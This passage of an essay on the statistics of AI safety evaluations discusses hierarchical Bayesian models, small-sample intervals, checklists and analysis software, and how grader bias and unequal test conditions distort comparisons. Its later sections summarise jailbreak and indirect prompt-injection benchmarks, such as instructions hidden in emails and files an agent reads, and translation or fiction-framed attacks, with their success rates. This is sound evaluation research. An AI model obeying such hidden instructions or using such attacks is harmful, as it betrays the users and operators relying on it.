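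NIST says that mixed models offer some ways to check their added assumptions, which can expose problems with a benchmark. The overview doesn't list these checks, but one of its charts gives an example. The estimated difficulties in the chart are higher for chemistry questions than for physics or biology questions. A single normal distribution for all items doesn't account for this difference, but adding a term for the subject would. With several runs per item, an analyst can also check whether a model's advantage is the same on every item. But plotting the estimated difficulties can't show that the questions represent those outside the benchmark.

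### HiBayES

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has developed a Bayesian version of this approach. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, describe evaluations as a hierarchy in which runs belong to items, items to subdomains such as one coding benchmark, and subdomains to domains such as coding. For a comparison of two language models, their equations amount to this:

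correct answers ~ Binomial(n, p), with logit(p) = subdomain effect

subdomain effect = domain effect + σ₃ × z₃

domain effect = model effect + σ₂ × z₂

model effect = overall average + σ₁ × z₁

Each z is a draw from a standard normal distribution, and each σ controls how far effects at that level can differ. The model therefore moves the estimates for related benchmarks closer together, which statisticians call partial pooling. A Bayesian analysis also needs a prior, a distribution that describes which values are plausible before the data are considered. The result is a credible interval, which contains the true value with 95% probability if the model and prior are right.

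Luettgau and colleagues say their method gives robust results with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, but their examples don't test this. The comparison of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet uses between 257 and 3,498 items per benchmark, and it finds the same two differences as ordinary t-tests. They call another example, an agent benchmark with 165 tasks, a low-data setting because each model attempted each task about ten times, but it has 11,650 observations in total. They also report no simulations with known true values, which would show how often the intervals contain those values.

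With little data, the priors have a large influence. In the two-model comparison, the prior on each σ puts most of its weight below 0.1 on the log-odds scale, where A and B differ by 0.54. If they were the only two models and the 200 requests the only benchmark, an approximate calculation suggests these priors would shrink the six-point gap to two points. Shrinking differences prevents some false positives, but a safety evaluator may not want to start from the belief that two models are nearly identical. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating data from the priors before the analysis. This would probably reveal the problem if the analyst thought to look at differences between models.

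Their rule for declaring two models equivalent is a worse problem in small samples. They conclude that two models perform equally well if one model's interval lies completely inside the other's. A model tested on less data has a wider interval, which is more likely to contain the other model's. Suppose a fictional model D responds unsafely to two of ten requests. With a uniform prior, its interval runs from about 4% to 48%. A's interval, from about 6% to 15%, lies inside it, so D counts as equally safe under their rule, although D's true violation rate could easily be 30%.

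The two-model equations also have no term for items, although both models answered the same questions, and no term for the passages in RACE-H, one of the benchmarks. So an analyst can use a hierarchical model and still make errors 3 and 4. Luettgau and colleagues' framework allows terms for both items and passages.

The agent example is better evidence for their approach. The AI models usually passed every attempt at a task or failed every attempt, so most success rates were 0% or 100%. Luettgau and colleagues compared an ordinary binomial model with a beta-binomial one, which lets the success probability vary further for each combination of AI model, task and setting, much as v does. The beta-binomial model predicted the data better. Comparing statistical models this way can show that a term like v is missing, if the analyst has repeated runs and thinks to try a model that includes one.

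### Small samples

In the simulations of small benchmarks mentioned earlier, Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true success rates and generated 200 datasets for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). They then counted how often various intervals contained the true rate. In a calculation based on the same set-up, the usual 95% interval, which uses the normal approximation, contains the true rate about 50% of the time with three items, 77% with 10, 87% with 30 and 92.5% with 100.

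| Comparison | Normal approximation | What did better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One model, independent items | Too narrow, up to at least 100 items | Wilson interval, or Bayesian with a uniform prior |
| One model, clustered items | Too narrow, even with clustered standard errors | Bayesian model with clusters |
| Two models, different items | Far too narrow with few items | Bayesian; Fisher's exact test is safe but often too cautious |
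| Two models, same items | Far too narrow with few items | Bayesian, preferably paired |

The bootstrap, which many evaluators consider the safe choice, also did badly. It only resamples the observed scores, so if the data contain no failures, the resamples won't either.

Some of these simulations were difficult cases, with an average intraclass correlation of about 0.6 in the clusters, slightly above Miller's implied figure for DROP. When both models had the same true rate on shared items, the paired normal and paired Bayesian intervals contained the true difference about equally often. False positives occur only when the true rates are equal, so the Bayesian method mainly helps to estimate real differences.

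The approximation is worse when violation rates are low. If a model's true violation rate is 2%, a test with 100 items will find no failures 13% of the time. The usual interval then has zero width and misses the true rate, so it can contain the true rate at most 87% of the time.

### Zero failures in 50 attempts

Suppose a model responds safely to all 50 independent harmful requests in a test. The usual standard error is √(0 × 1 / 50) = 0, as if the test had proved the model perfectly safe. The Wilson interval avoids this by computing the standard error from each possible true failure rate instead of the observed one. With no failures, the upper limit of the 95% interval is z² / (n + z²) = 3.84 / 53.84, or 7.1%. The Clopper–Pearson interval finds the highest failure rate p at which 50 safe responses would occur 2.5% of the time, by solving (1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.025.

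| Method | 95% interval for the violation rate |
| --- | --- |
| Normal approximation or bootstrap | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 0% to 7.1% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 7.1% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.05% to 7.0% |
| Bayesian, Normal(0, 1) prior on the log-odds | 1.7% to 13% |

The last row uses a seemingly harmless prior, which HiBayES also uses for its overall average. On the log-odds scale, it assumes that the violation rate is probably between 12% and 88%. A model with a true rate of 1% would pass all 50 requests about 60% of the time, and the interval would then exclude the true rate. Lei and Si (2025) found the same weakness in *Calibrating hierarchical Bayesian domain inference for a proportion*, a study of survey statistics. With this prior, 95% intervals contained the true value 81% of the time with five observations and 88% with 50, averaged over all possible rates. Coverage reached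 95% only for true rates between about 25% and 75%, which are higher than a safety evaluator would hope to see.

The same problem affects comparisons between models. If the first model fails none of 50 requests and a second fails five of them, the normal approximation gives a p-value of 0.02, whether or not the results are paired by request. The exact McNemar test gives 0.06.

All of these intervals assume 50 independent requests. If the evaluators instead ran five requests ten times each, and the runs of a request always agreed, the Clopper–Pearson limit would be 52% instead of 7.1%. We can't tell from fifty safe responses which figure is closer, because the correlation between runs can't be estimated when every score is zero. The clustered standard error is also zero. A Bayesian model with clusters would give a sensible-looking answer, but its estimate of the correlation would come from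 the prior.

D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, show that a better formula for small samples doesn't remove the need to account for how runs are grouped within set-ups and tasks. They tested AI agents on mobile apps, where success rates on a single set-up were nearly always 0% or 100%. In simulations based on these results, with three runs of one set-up, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate 25% of the time and the Wilson interval about 95%. For the average score across all the apps, bootstrap intervals contained the true value 17% of the time when the bootstrap redrew only the runs, 56% when it also redrew the set-ups (the data, the visual theme and the starting screen), and 95% when it redrew the tasks too. It never redrew the apps, which D'Oro and colleagues chose deliberately, so the intervals apply to other tasks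 in these apps but not to other apps.

### Do richer models only move the assumptions?

A mixed model arguably replaces a few familiar assumptions with several less familiar ones. One is that the model effect β is the same for every item. An odds ratio of 3.4 raises the chance of an unsafe response from 2% to 6.5% on one item and from 50% to 77% on another. If B is really worse by the same number of percentage points on every item, or worse only on jailbreaks, a single β describes the difference badly. The 22 disagreements between A and B are too few to tell these possibilities apart, so a check of the constant effect would nearly always pass, much as Levene's test often does in small samples.

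In an example with real scores, Llewellyn and colleagues analysed one language model's responses to a set of attacks in several ways. The ordinary method gave a success rate of 31%, with an interval from 22% to 40%. Their main model, which groups prompts with similar meanings, gave 26%, with an interval from 24% to 28%. When people had labelled the groups, the result was 20%, with an interval of no visible width. The estimates differ partly because the ordinary method weights every prompt equally, while the other two weight every group equally. So the choice of model changed both the quantity being estimated and the uncertainty.

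Luettgau and colleagues reply that every analysis makes assumptions, and that a Bayesian model at least makes them explicit, so others can criticise them. This is a good argument for publishing the equation, because a reader of *Beyond State-of-the-Art* can see which terms are missing, while a reader who finds an unexplained ± in a system card can't. The argument is weaker for readers who can't judge whether a prior of 0.1 on the log-odds scale is narrow, who probably include many people who rely on safety results.

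Writing the equation can also expose a flaw in the design. Suppose one grader scored all of A's responses and another scored all of B's. If the analyst adds a term for the grader, ordinary regression can't separate the grader effect from the AI model effect, and most software drops one of the two terms or gives a warning. A Bayesian model gives an interval for each effect. With equal priors, it attributes half of the gap to the grader and half to the AI model, regardless of the true effects. If nobody recorded who graded what, neither method can include the grader term.

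## Do guided checks reduce errors in practice?

Every method described so far requires the analyst to know which scores belong together. A guided workflow can help by reminding analysts of the assumptions, making them declare the study's design before any test runs, or changing the software's default test. There is little evidence that any of these reduces errors. The largest randomised trial of a checklist found almost no effect. Developers have tried out tools that ask for the design, but mainly on textbook examples. The case for better defaults is strongest for unequal variances, which matter little in most safety comparisons.

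### How often analysts check assumptions

In *Are assumptions of well-known statistical techniques checked, and why (not)?*, Hoekstra, Kiers and Johnson (2012) watched 30 PhD students from Dutch psychology departments analyse six invented datasets each. The students used SPSS and could consult books or the internet, though only two did. They correctly checked for normality in 12% of the analyses and for equal variances in 23%. Nobody considered a test such as Welch's, which would have made the variance check unnecessary.

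In a questionnaire afterwards, most of the students could not name the assumptions. Even when given the names, only a minority knew how to check for a violation or what to do about one. Few said they had skipped checks because the test was robust to the violation, which is the reason some statisticians skip them. Hoekstra and colleagues conclude that the students skipped checks from lack of knowledge rather than by deliberate choice.

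The study's own intervals contain error 5. They are 8% to 18% for normality and 18% to 30% for equal variances, which matches the formula for 180 independent analyses, but 30 students produced those analyses. If each student had behaved the same way every time, the normality interval would be about 5% to 28%. The conclusion would still hold, because even 28% is low.

Surveys of published papers also found that few reported their assumption checks fully. Ernst and Albers (2017), in *Regression assumptions in clinical psychology research practice*, found that 92% of the papers using linear regression were unclear about their assumption checks. According to *Assumption-checking rather than (just) testing*, only 2% of the papers in that review were both transparent and correct. *Statistical Assumptions in Orthopaedic Literature* examined 201 studies that used regression, and none reported checking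 all the necessary assumptions. Some researchers probably ran checks without reporting them, so these surveys may underestimate how often people check. Hoekstra and colleagues avoided this problem by watching people work.

None of this shows how often analysts overlook dependence. Hoekstra and colleagues studied only normality and equal variances, and most of their task descriptions said the participants had been selected at random, so the students had no clusters or pairs to find.

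### Checklists

If lack of knowledge is the problem, a list of things to check might solve it. The best test of this idea comes from animal research, where the ARRIVE guidelines set out what a paper should report. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance with the ARRIVE guidelines* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) covered 1,689 manuscripts submitted to the journal *PLOS ONE*. For half of them, chosen at random, the journal asked the authors to complete a checklist giving the page on which they had addressed each item. Trained reviewers who didn't know which group a manuscript belonged to then compared each of the 672 accepted manuscripts with the guidelines.

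No manuscript in either group complied fully. The median manuscript met 36.8% of the relevant items without the checklist and 39.5% with it. Only one of the 38 items, the description of how the animals were kept, improved significantly.

| What the paper should report | No checklist | Checklist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How the animals were kept | 52.1% | 74.1% |
| Statistical methods | 87.5% | 89.9% |
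| Unit of analysis | 44.1% | 44.5% |
| How the researchers checked the test's assumptions | 10.1% | 12.8% |
| How they chose the sample size | 3.5% | 7.5% |

The unit of analysis and the assumption checks matter most here. The 95% interval for the improvement is about −7 to 8 percentage points for the unit of analysis and about −2 to 8 for the assumption checks. If the ratings are reliable, a large benefit is therefore unlikely.

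When two reviewers independently judged whether a paper stated the unit of analysis for at least one test, they agreed slightly less often than expected by chance. A third reviewer settled the disagreements, but ratings this noisy could have hidden a real improvement. The low agreement also suggests that "What is the unit of analysis?" is a poor checklist question. People would probably answer "Did both models get the same items?" more consistently.

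The checklist may have failed because nobody compared the authors' answers with their manuscripts, so an author could enter any page number for each item and still proceed to peer review. *Linear regression reporting practices for health researchers, a cross-sectional meta-research study* describes the same weakness in medicine, citing Blanco and colleagues' check of 12 randomised trials, in which only one article fully followed the reporting guidelines. The request also slowed the process, raising the median time in the journal's editorial office from six days to nine.

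Other evidence on checklists is mixed. *Narrative Review of Statistical Reporting Checklists, Mandatory Statistical Editing* found no evidence that instructions to authors or statistical checklists improve the quality of methods or reporting. But Hair and colleagues cite non-randomised studies of ten *Nature* journals, where reporting improved more than in comparison journals after editors made a different checklist compulsory. Having a person check the statistics may also help. The Embassy of Good Science, a research integrity website, summarises a randomised trial, *Statistical reviewers improve reporting in biomedical articles*, which found that adding a statistical reviewer improved the final quality of papers.

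Language model research has its own checklists. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir et al., 2025), written by 22 researchers and last revised in June 2026, contains eight guidelines. Each separates requirements from recommendations, and a checklist arranges the tasks by the sections of a typical paper. The guideline on benchmarks calls for inferential statistics "where applicable". This addresses error 1, the missing test, but not the choice of a valid test. Baltes and colleagues say their guidelines don't replace guidance on how to design particular kinds of study. The workflow for psychology and the SafeLLM4SE package discussed earlier go further, since both include a question about whether the data are paired.

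In 2019, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, introduced a reproducibility checklist that includes statistical reporting. Only 16% of the papers in Bean and colleagues' survey used tests or uncertainty estimates, so the checklist has evidently not made them routine across the field. This figure can't show whether the rate would have been lower without the checklist.

### Statcheck

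Statcheck is a program that finds errors in finished papers. As Etemady and Roettger (2025) explain in *Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental linguistics*, it searches the text for test results in American Psychological Association format, recalculates each p-value from the test statistic and degrees of freedom, and flags any that don't match. In their example, a paper reports p < 0.05 for a statistic that gives 0.053. They ran the program on 13,065 articles, of which 6,268 contained results it could assess. In 49% of those articles at least one p-value didn't match, and in 12% a mismatch changed whether the result was significant.

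*Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline* (Nuijten and Wicherts, 2024) compared two psychology journals that began using statcheck during peer review with two similar journals that did not. It covered more than 7,000 articles and 147,000 test results from before and after the change. Both mismatches overall and those that affected significance fell "considerably" more steeply in the journals that used statcheck. Nuijten and Wicherts preregistered the analysis and call the evidence preliminary.

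That caution is justified, because only four journals took part and nobody assigned statcheck to them at random. If another change, such as a new editor or a data-sharing rule, happened at the two statcheck journals at about the same time, its effect would be hard to separate from statcheck's. An exact test that treats each journal as one observation can't give a two-sided p-value below 2/6, or about 0.33, however many articles the journals publish.

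Still, statcheck has an advantage over the ARRIVE checklist. It identifies the particular number that is wrong, so an editor can ask the author to correct it, whereas authors using a checklist have to look for their own mistakes.

Statcheck can't detect errors that come from shared items, related items or repeated runs. Suppose an analyst pools all five runs of the fictional models A and B and reports a t statistic of 4.0 with 1,998 degrees of freedom and a p-value below 0.001. The three numbers are consistent, so statcheck doesn't flag them, although the correct p-value could be 0.06. Statcheck can also flag correct results. If an analyst applies the standard correction of multiplying a p-value by the number of comparisons, the p-value no longer matches the printed statistic.

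Statcheck would find very little to check in the system cards described earlier, because their tables give percentages and ± values instead of test statistics. Even in journals that use the right format, it detects only about 60% of test results. A similar program for AI evaluations could recalculate each ± value from the violation rate and the number of items, and flag any that don't match the reported value. Such a program would have drawn attention to the two harmless response rates whose ± values differed by a factor of more than four, but it would need the number of items, which developers often leave out.

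### Tea

*Tea* (Jun, Daum and colleagues, 2019) presents a programming language for people who understand their study but lack statistical expertise. Users describe the study instead of naming a test, and the software selects every test that is valid for it.

Their main example asks whether imprisonment was more likely in southern US states than elsewhere in 1960. The user makes five declarations:

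1. The data are in a particular file, with one observation per row.
2. Region is a category with two values, and the probability of imprisonment is a number between 0 and 1.
3. The study is observational, with region as the explanatory variable and imprisonment as the outcome.
4. The outcome is normally distributed, and the significance threshold is 0.05.
5. The hypothesis is that the probability is higher in the south.

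Tea stores each test as a list of preconditions. Student's t-test, for instance, needs two groups, a numerical outcome, independent observations, normality and equal variances. A logic solver removes the tests that conflict with the declarations, and Tea then checks the remaining preconditions on the data, using Levene's test for equal variances. It runs every test that passes and lists the results with the most powerful test first. If no test passes, Tea uses a bootstrap.

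In this example, Student's test passes Tea's checks and gives a p-value of 0.00012. Welch's test gives 0.00065 and the Mann–Whitney test gives 0.00009. Tea therefore uses the kind of preliminary variance test criticised earlier, although here it does not change the conclusion.

Tea relies on the user to indicate dependence by naming a column that identifies each participant or item. Without such a column, it treats all rows as independent. The example doesn't name one, so Tea treats every state as a separate observation, although neighbouring states may well have had similar laws and courts.

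Jun and colleagues tested Tea on 12 worked examples from two statistics textbooks. Tea selected the textbook's test in nine of them. In the other three, it found that the data were not normal and used a method that doesn't require normality. Its results agreed with the textbook's on significance in all 12. Two of the examples have identical p-values for the same three tests, so they apparently share a dataset, which probably leaves 11 separate cases.

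Jun and colleagues also ran every other test that the data allowed, to represent the choices a novice might make. In two of the 12 examples, some of these tests changed the conclusion. In one of those two examples, which had paired data, the correct paired t-test gave a p-value of 0.031, while Student's test, which ignores the pairs, gave 0.107. Tea rejected Student's test and so avoided error 3.

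This shows that Tea applies its rules correctly when the declarations are correct. It is little evidence about novices, because none took part. A novice who didn't realise that the data were paired might not have declared the pairs, and Tea would then have treated the rows as independent. Jun and colleagues write that only a study with non-expert users could establish whether Tea is easier to use than ordinary software. They cite a study of an earlier tool, Statsplorer, which automatically checks for normality and equal variances. Students who used it did better in a later statistics lecture, which is evidence about learning rather than about errors in their own analyses.

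For A and B, the result would depend on how much the user declares. With 400 rows of zeros and ones and no item column, Tea would probably choose the Mann–Whitney test, which gives a p-value of 0.07. If the user named the item column, Tea would probably choose the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which gives 0.01 for the 17 and 5 disagreements used earlier. If the 200 items were rewordings of 40 requests, the correct p-value would be about 0.09, but the 2019 version of Tea has no test for clustered pairs. A user who declared the pairs honestly would probably still get 0.01 and be too confident in the difference.

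### AgroDesign

*AgroDesign* (Gul, 2026) presents a newer Python package for farm experiments that handles several levels of grouping. The user names the experimental design, and the software derives the statistical model from it. Agriculture is a good source for this idea because its experiments often have groups within groups.

A simple case is a block experiment, where the researcher grows every variety of a crop in each part, or block, of a field. Soil quality varies between blocks, so the analysis should compare varieties within each block. In Gul's example, the F statistic for the difference between varieties is 320. If the analyst had forgotten the blocks, the variation between them would have counted as noise and F would have been only 64. Comparing two models on shared items has the same structure, with items as blocks and models as varieties, and the corresponding test is the paired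 t-test.

A split-plot experiment applies treatments at two levels. For example, a researcher might irrigate whole plots but plant several varieties within each plot. Irrigation then differs only between plots, so if plots vary, its effect needs a larger standard error than the effect of variety. Vaid's networks of AI agents have a similar structure, because the warnings went to whole networks. AgroDesign selects the standard error for each comparison from the declared design. Analysts get this step wrong when they count 764 agents, instead of four networks, as the independent units.

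But Gul's evidence that it selects correctly is weak. In the split-plot example, the variance between plots and the variance within them are both 0.111, so the F statistic for irrigation is 5,637 whichever one the software uses, and the example can't reveal a wrong choice. A better test would use two very different variances. The datasets are also all synthetic and balanced, and Gul reports no study with users.

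AgroDesign automatically checks only normality and equal variances. Two of the examples fail the normality check, and the software reports this without changing the analysis. However, it uses a significance test to choose which conclusions to show. If an interaction is significant, for example because the best variety depends on irrigation, it reports the combinations, and otherwise it reports overall effects. With few observations, the test would easily miss an interaction, so an evaluator who used such a rule to compare A and B might conclude that B is worse on all kinds of request when it is worse only on jailbreaks.

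AgroDesign cannot detect a wrongly declared design. If a user describes 200 rewordings as 200 separate requests, it will derive the wrong model. But a reader who sees "200 independent requests" in the code can check that description against the benchmark, which they couldn't do if they had only a p-value.

### Minitab's default

The Assistant in Minitab, a commercial statistics package, handles unequal variances by always running Welch's test. Minitab's *2-Sample t-Test* gives the reasons. The classical F test for equal variances is unreliable when scores are not normal, and Levene's test often misses real differences in variance. Two populations also rarely have exactly the same variance, so the slight advantage of Student's test when variances are equal has little practical value.

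Minitab's statisticians simulated 10,000 pairs of samples for each of many conditions and found the same pattern as Zimmerman and Zumbo. With groups of 20 and 10, and twice the standard deviation in the smaller group, Student's test gave false positives 11.5% of the time and Welch's 5.3%. Welch's test did noticeably worse only in very small groups of unequal size. With groups of five and three and equal variances, it was slightly too cautious, giving false positives 3.9% of the time.

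The Assistant also prints a report card with checks of normality, unusual values and sample size. For A and B, the card would mark normality as not an issue because both models have at least 15 scores. It would flag all 52 unsafe responses as unusual, because more than three quarters of each model's scores are zero and the outlier rule then counts any other value as extreme. A user who followed the usual advice to investigate outliers would examine every failure in the benchmark.

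The sample size check would be more helpful. If the user said that a six-point difference matters, the Assistant would warn that the test has too little power and that 80% power requires about 490 items per model. This warning beside the system-card results would have made it harder to call them "comparable".

The rule about 15 scores can mislead when failures are rare. For example, the fictional model C refused all 20 of its requests. Welch's test greatly overstates the evidence when A is compared with C, yet the report card would show no warning about normality. Minitab has a separate procedure for percentages, but the analyst has to know to choose it.

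The report card has no check for independence. Minitab describes the test as a comparison of "two independent groups", and the user has to decide whether the data fit that description.

### Defaults compared with declarations

The most rigorous evidence is on reminders, and it is mostly negative. Of the three mechanisms, changing the default has the best case for preventing an error. The false positive rates in Minitab's simulations apply to anyone who runs the test on similar data, even if they have never heard of equal variances, whereas a checklist works only if people read, understand and act on it.

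Hoekstra and colleagues also found a sign that analysts follow software defaults. SPSS prints Levene's test automatically with a t-test, and the students often used it to choose between Student's and Welch's tests. They didn't run a preliminary test in any other analysis. This evidence is only observational, since the students weren't assigned to different versions of the software, but it suggests that defaults can spread bad habits as well as prevent them.

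The t-test function in R, a statistical programming language, uses Welch's test by default, while the one in SciPy, a widely used Python library, pools the variances unless the analyst changes a setting. Both treat the two sets of scores as separate samples unless the analyst asks for a paired test, and when the scores come from the same benchmark, this default does more harm than pooling the variances.

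A default can fix pairing if the evaluation software records which item produced each score, as it normally does. The software could then average repeated runs and pair the models without prompting the user. Related items are harder to handle because somebody has to supply the column that links each item to its source. If that column is missing, the software must either treat all items as unrelated or require the user to declare the design. Requiring a declaration has the weakest evidence of the three mechanisms, but it is the only one that can supply the missing information.

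### AI models as analysts

Researchers increasingly use language models to run their analyses, and studies of human analysts may not predict how well guided checks work in those cases. Hoekstra's students mostly didn't know the assumptions. A current language model can list the assumptions of a t-test when asked, so a reminder may help it less, or may help more because the model processes every line. The model could also list the assumptions correctly and still run the test the user named when they don't hold.

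Unlike Tea, a language model can read the requests, the benchmark's documentation and the evaluation code, so it might detect that 200 requests are rewordings of 40. It can't detect this from only a column of scores and a column of model names, and neither can other software. The information the user provides may therefore matter as much as the model's capability.

In guidelines that cover the use of language models for data analysis, Baltes and colleagues ask researchers to declare the model's role, publish a record of the session and validate the model's output against human judgement. The record would be especially useful for a model comparison because it would show whether the AI analyst was told about the repeated runs and related items, or was only given a file and told to run a t-test.

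None of the trials and user studies described here tested AI analysts, and none used AI evaluation data. Researchers could run such a test fairly cheaply by creating several hundred fictional datasets with known pairs and clusters, giving each to a language model with and without the five design questions, and counting how often it chose a valid analysis. They could also remove the item column from some of the files to see whether the model requests it. They would need many datasets because repeated runs on the same few would form clusters too.

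## Which invalid comparisons would pass every assumption check?

Equal variances and independence are conditions on random error. A comparison can meet both and still be wrong, because the recorded violation rates can differ for reasons unrelated to the models' safety. A valid test detects such a difference as readily as one caused by a difference in safety.

### Graders that err more on one model

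Suppose the fictional models A and B are equally safe. Each responds unsafely to 20 of the 200 requests, which are all unrelated this time. An automatic grader catches 18 of the 20 unsafe responses for each model but wrongly flags more of B's safe responses than of A's, perhaps because B explains at length what it is refusing to do.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe responses | 20 | 20 |
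| Unsafe responses that the grader flags | 18 | 18 |
| Safe responses that the grader flags | 2 of 180 | 14 of 180 |
| Recorded violation rate | 10% | 16% |

If the flags overlap as the failures did in the earlier example, the exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.017. The test's assumptions hold, because the requests are unrelated and the grading of one response doesn't affect another. More data would make the false conclusion look stronger. With 1,000 requests and the same error rates, the p-value would be below 10⁻⁸.

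Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the general formula:

expected recorded rate = true rate × share of unsafe responses flagged + (1 − true rate) × share of safe responses flagged

The problem can still occur when a grader is equally accurate on both models. In their example, a grader is 80% accurate on two models that both have a true rate of 50%, but it records 46% for one and 60% for the other because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each. They also cite a real case in which graders often wrongly marked one of Claude 2.1's types of refusal as harmful, but rarely made this mistake on other models.

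*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured the effect on questions with known answers, using two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points when Mistral Large was the grader.

| Subject | True lead | Grader's raw scores | Corrected with shared error rates | Corrected with labels for each model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
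| Mathematics | 0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Biology | 4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | 14.9 |

The 95% intervals for the raw score differences exclude zero in both subjects, so the grader turned a tie into a significant difference in mathematics and reversed the order in biology. The first correction solves the formula above for the true rate, but it assumes that the grader's error rates are the same for both models, and here it made the results worse. The second combines the grader's scores with human labels for each model's own answers. It recovered the tie in mathematics and the right order in biology, but exaggerated Gemma's lead in biology. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also concludes that correcting a grader's bias requires a set of human labels.

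These were knowledge questions, but safety graders have the same weakness. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared several of them with 6,642 human labels. On responses to unmodified harmful requests, one grader was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for a larger Gemma model. Accuracy is probably higher in ordinary use, because the sample contained only responses that another grader had already flagged, which left out most of the easy refusals. Using several graders did not reliably fix the problem, because on some kinds of request they agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

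Even a grader with the same error rates on both models can hide a real difference. The grader in the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark misses 16.4% of hazardous responses and flags 37.9% of safe ones, according to Maple and colleagues. With those error rates, true violation rates of 10% and 16% would be measured as about 42% and 45%, and an unpaired test on 200 requests would detect the gap less than 10% of the time. Maple and colleagues therefore treat the absolute rates with caution and grade each system against a fixed reference. This is meant to offset part of the error that all systems share, but not error specific to one system.

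Adding items doesn't reduce model-specific error either. *Ask Which, Not How Good* calculates that with a single grader and a 0–5 scale, the smallest detectable difference never falls below 0.40 to 1.09 points, depending on the benchmark, no matter how many items evaluators add. The median improvement it found in published papers was 0.28 points.

### Unequal test conditions

If models A and B each have a 10% chance of producing a violation on any attempt, one attempt per request gives each a violation rate of 10%. If the evaluators allow a second attempt on B and count a request as a violation when either attempt produces one, B's rate is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. On 200 requests, that difference would typically have a p-value of about 0.01.

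*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows that the number of attempts can change which of two attacks looks stronger. Against the model Vicuna, an attack that rewrites the request beat one that hides it in a science-fiction story by 32 percentage points, but the rewriting attack had up to 25 responses and the story attack had one. When each was limited to five, the story attack won by 50 points. The change also reduced the number of separate rewriting searches, so the limit on responses may not explain the whole reversal. With 50 requests, both gaps are large enough to be statistically significant, so a valid test would have supported opposite conclusions about the same attacks.

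The software around a model can also change its score. AgentDojo is a benchmark that hides an attacker's instructions in the emails, files and web pages an agent reads. According to Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a reimplementation of the benchmark, attacks on one version of GPT-4o succeeded 47.7% of the time in the original software and 31.4% in the new software. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the rates were 7.3% and 8.5%. A developer who tested a new model in the new software and compared it with GPT-4o's original score could report a 16-point improvement for a model that was no safer. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) found a smaller difference when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 in two agent frameworks, with attack success rates of 9.5% and 12.5%.

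An instruction in the system prompt can also change what the test measures. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), no attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded under the default prompt, but in the logs the agent often put off acting when a financial task was vague. So the experimenters told it that it had enough information and should not ask for clarification. If they had done this for only one of two models, the comparison would have mixed resistance to attack with reluctance to act.

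### What counts as a successful attack

Two studies that both report an "attack success rate" may be measuring different things. One may report the share of attempts that succeed, and the other the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeds. In a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but participants achieved 13 of the 37 harmful behaviours they were aiming for (35.1%). For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 8.5% and 100%. Gemini was 17 times as vulnerable as Claude by the first measure but less than three times as vulnerable by the second. The second measure also depends on how many people tried.

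Chouldechova and colleagues examine an earlier study that compared two attacks on a Llama 2 model and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The first figure came from sampling 392 responses per request and keeping the one that looked most harmful, while the second came from a single response per request. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time, so the two rates are weak evidence of which attack is more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 requests to a smaller Llama 2 model with no attack. With 50 samples per request at a high temperature, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once.

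Definitions of a harmful response also vary. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. These attacks had a 96.0% success rate under a grader that looks only for refusal phrases, but 2.7% under a language model that judged how specific and convincing each answer was. The researchers read Vicuna's final responses and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six widely used graders and found that they define success differently, which makes results hard to compare across studies.

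Repeated attempts magnify a grader's mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of 50 unmodified requests 100 times. The model had refused all of them in the single-attempt test, but with 100 attempts the stricter grader counted half as successful. Some of these successes may be real. But if a grader wrongly flags only 1% of safe responses, independently each time, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail 63% of requests after 100 attempts.

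*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, found no single safety protocol that developers apply consistently to leading models. Organisations differ in how many attempts they allow, which graders they use and how they report results, so comparing rates from two publications risks all the problems above at once.

### Faulty items

Some items in safety benchmarks are not harmful. Suppose that 12 of the 200 requests (6%) are innocent questions, which A refuses and B answers and is marked as failing. These are 12 of the 17 requests that only B failed. Without them, each model fails 20 of 188 requests, and the gap disappears.

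Chouldechova and colleagues found such items, including a request for tips on using adult dating apps, in a set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier study. Of the ten prompts meant to violate OpenAI's rules on political activity, they judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable.

The best measured example of invalid questions changing a ranking comes from GSM8K, a benchmark of school math problems. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) report that about 5% of its questions are invalid, and nearly 9% (88 of 997) in the part they used for their own tests. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom before the benchmark was revised and second from the top afterwards. Strong models solve nearly all the valid problems, so their order can depend mostly on the invalid ones.

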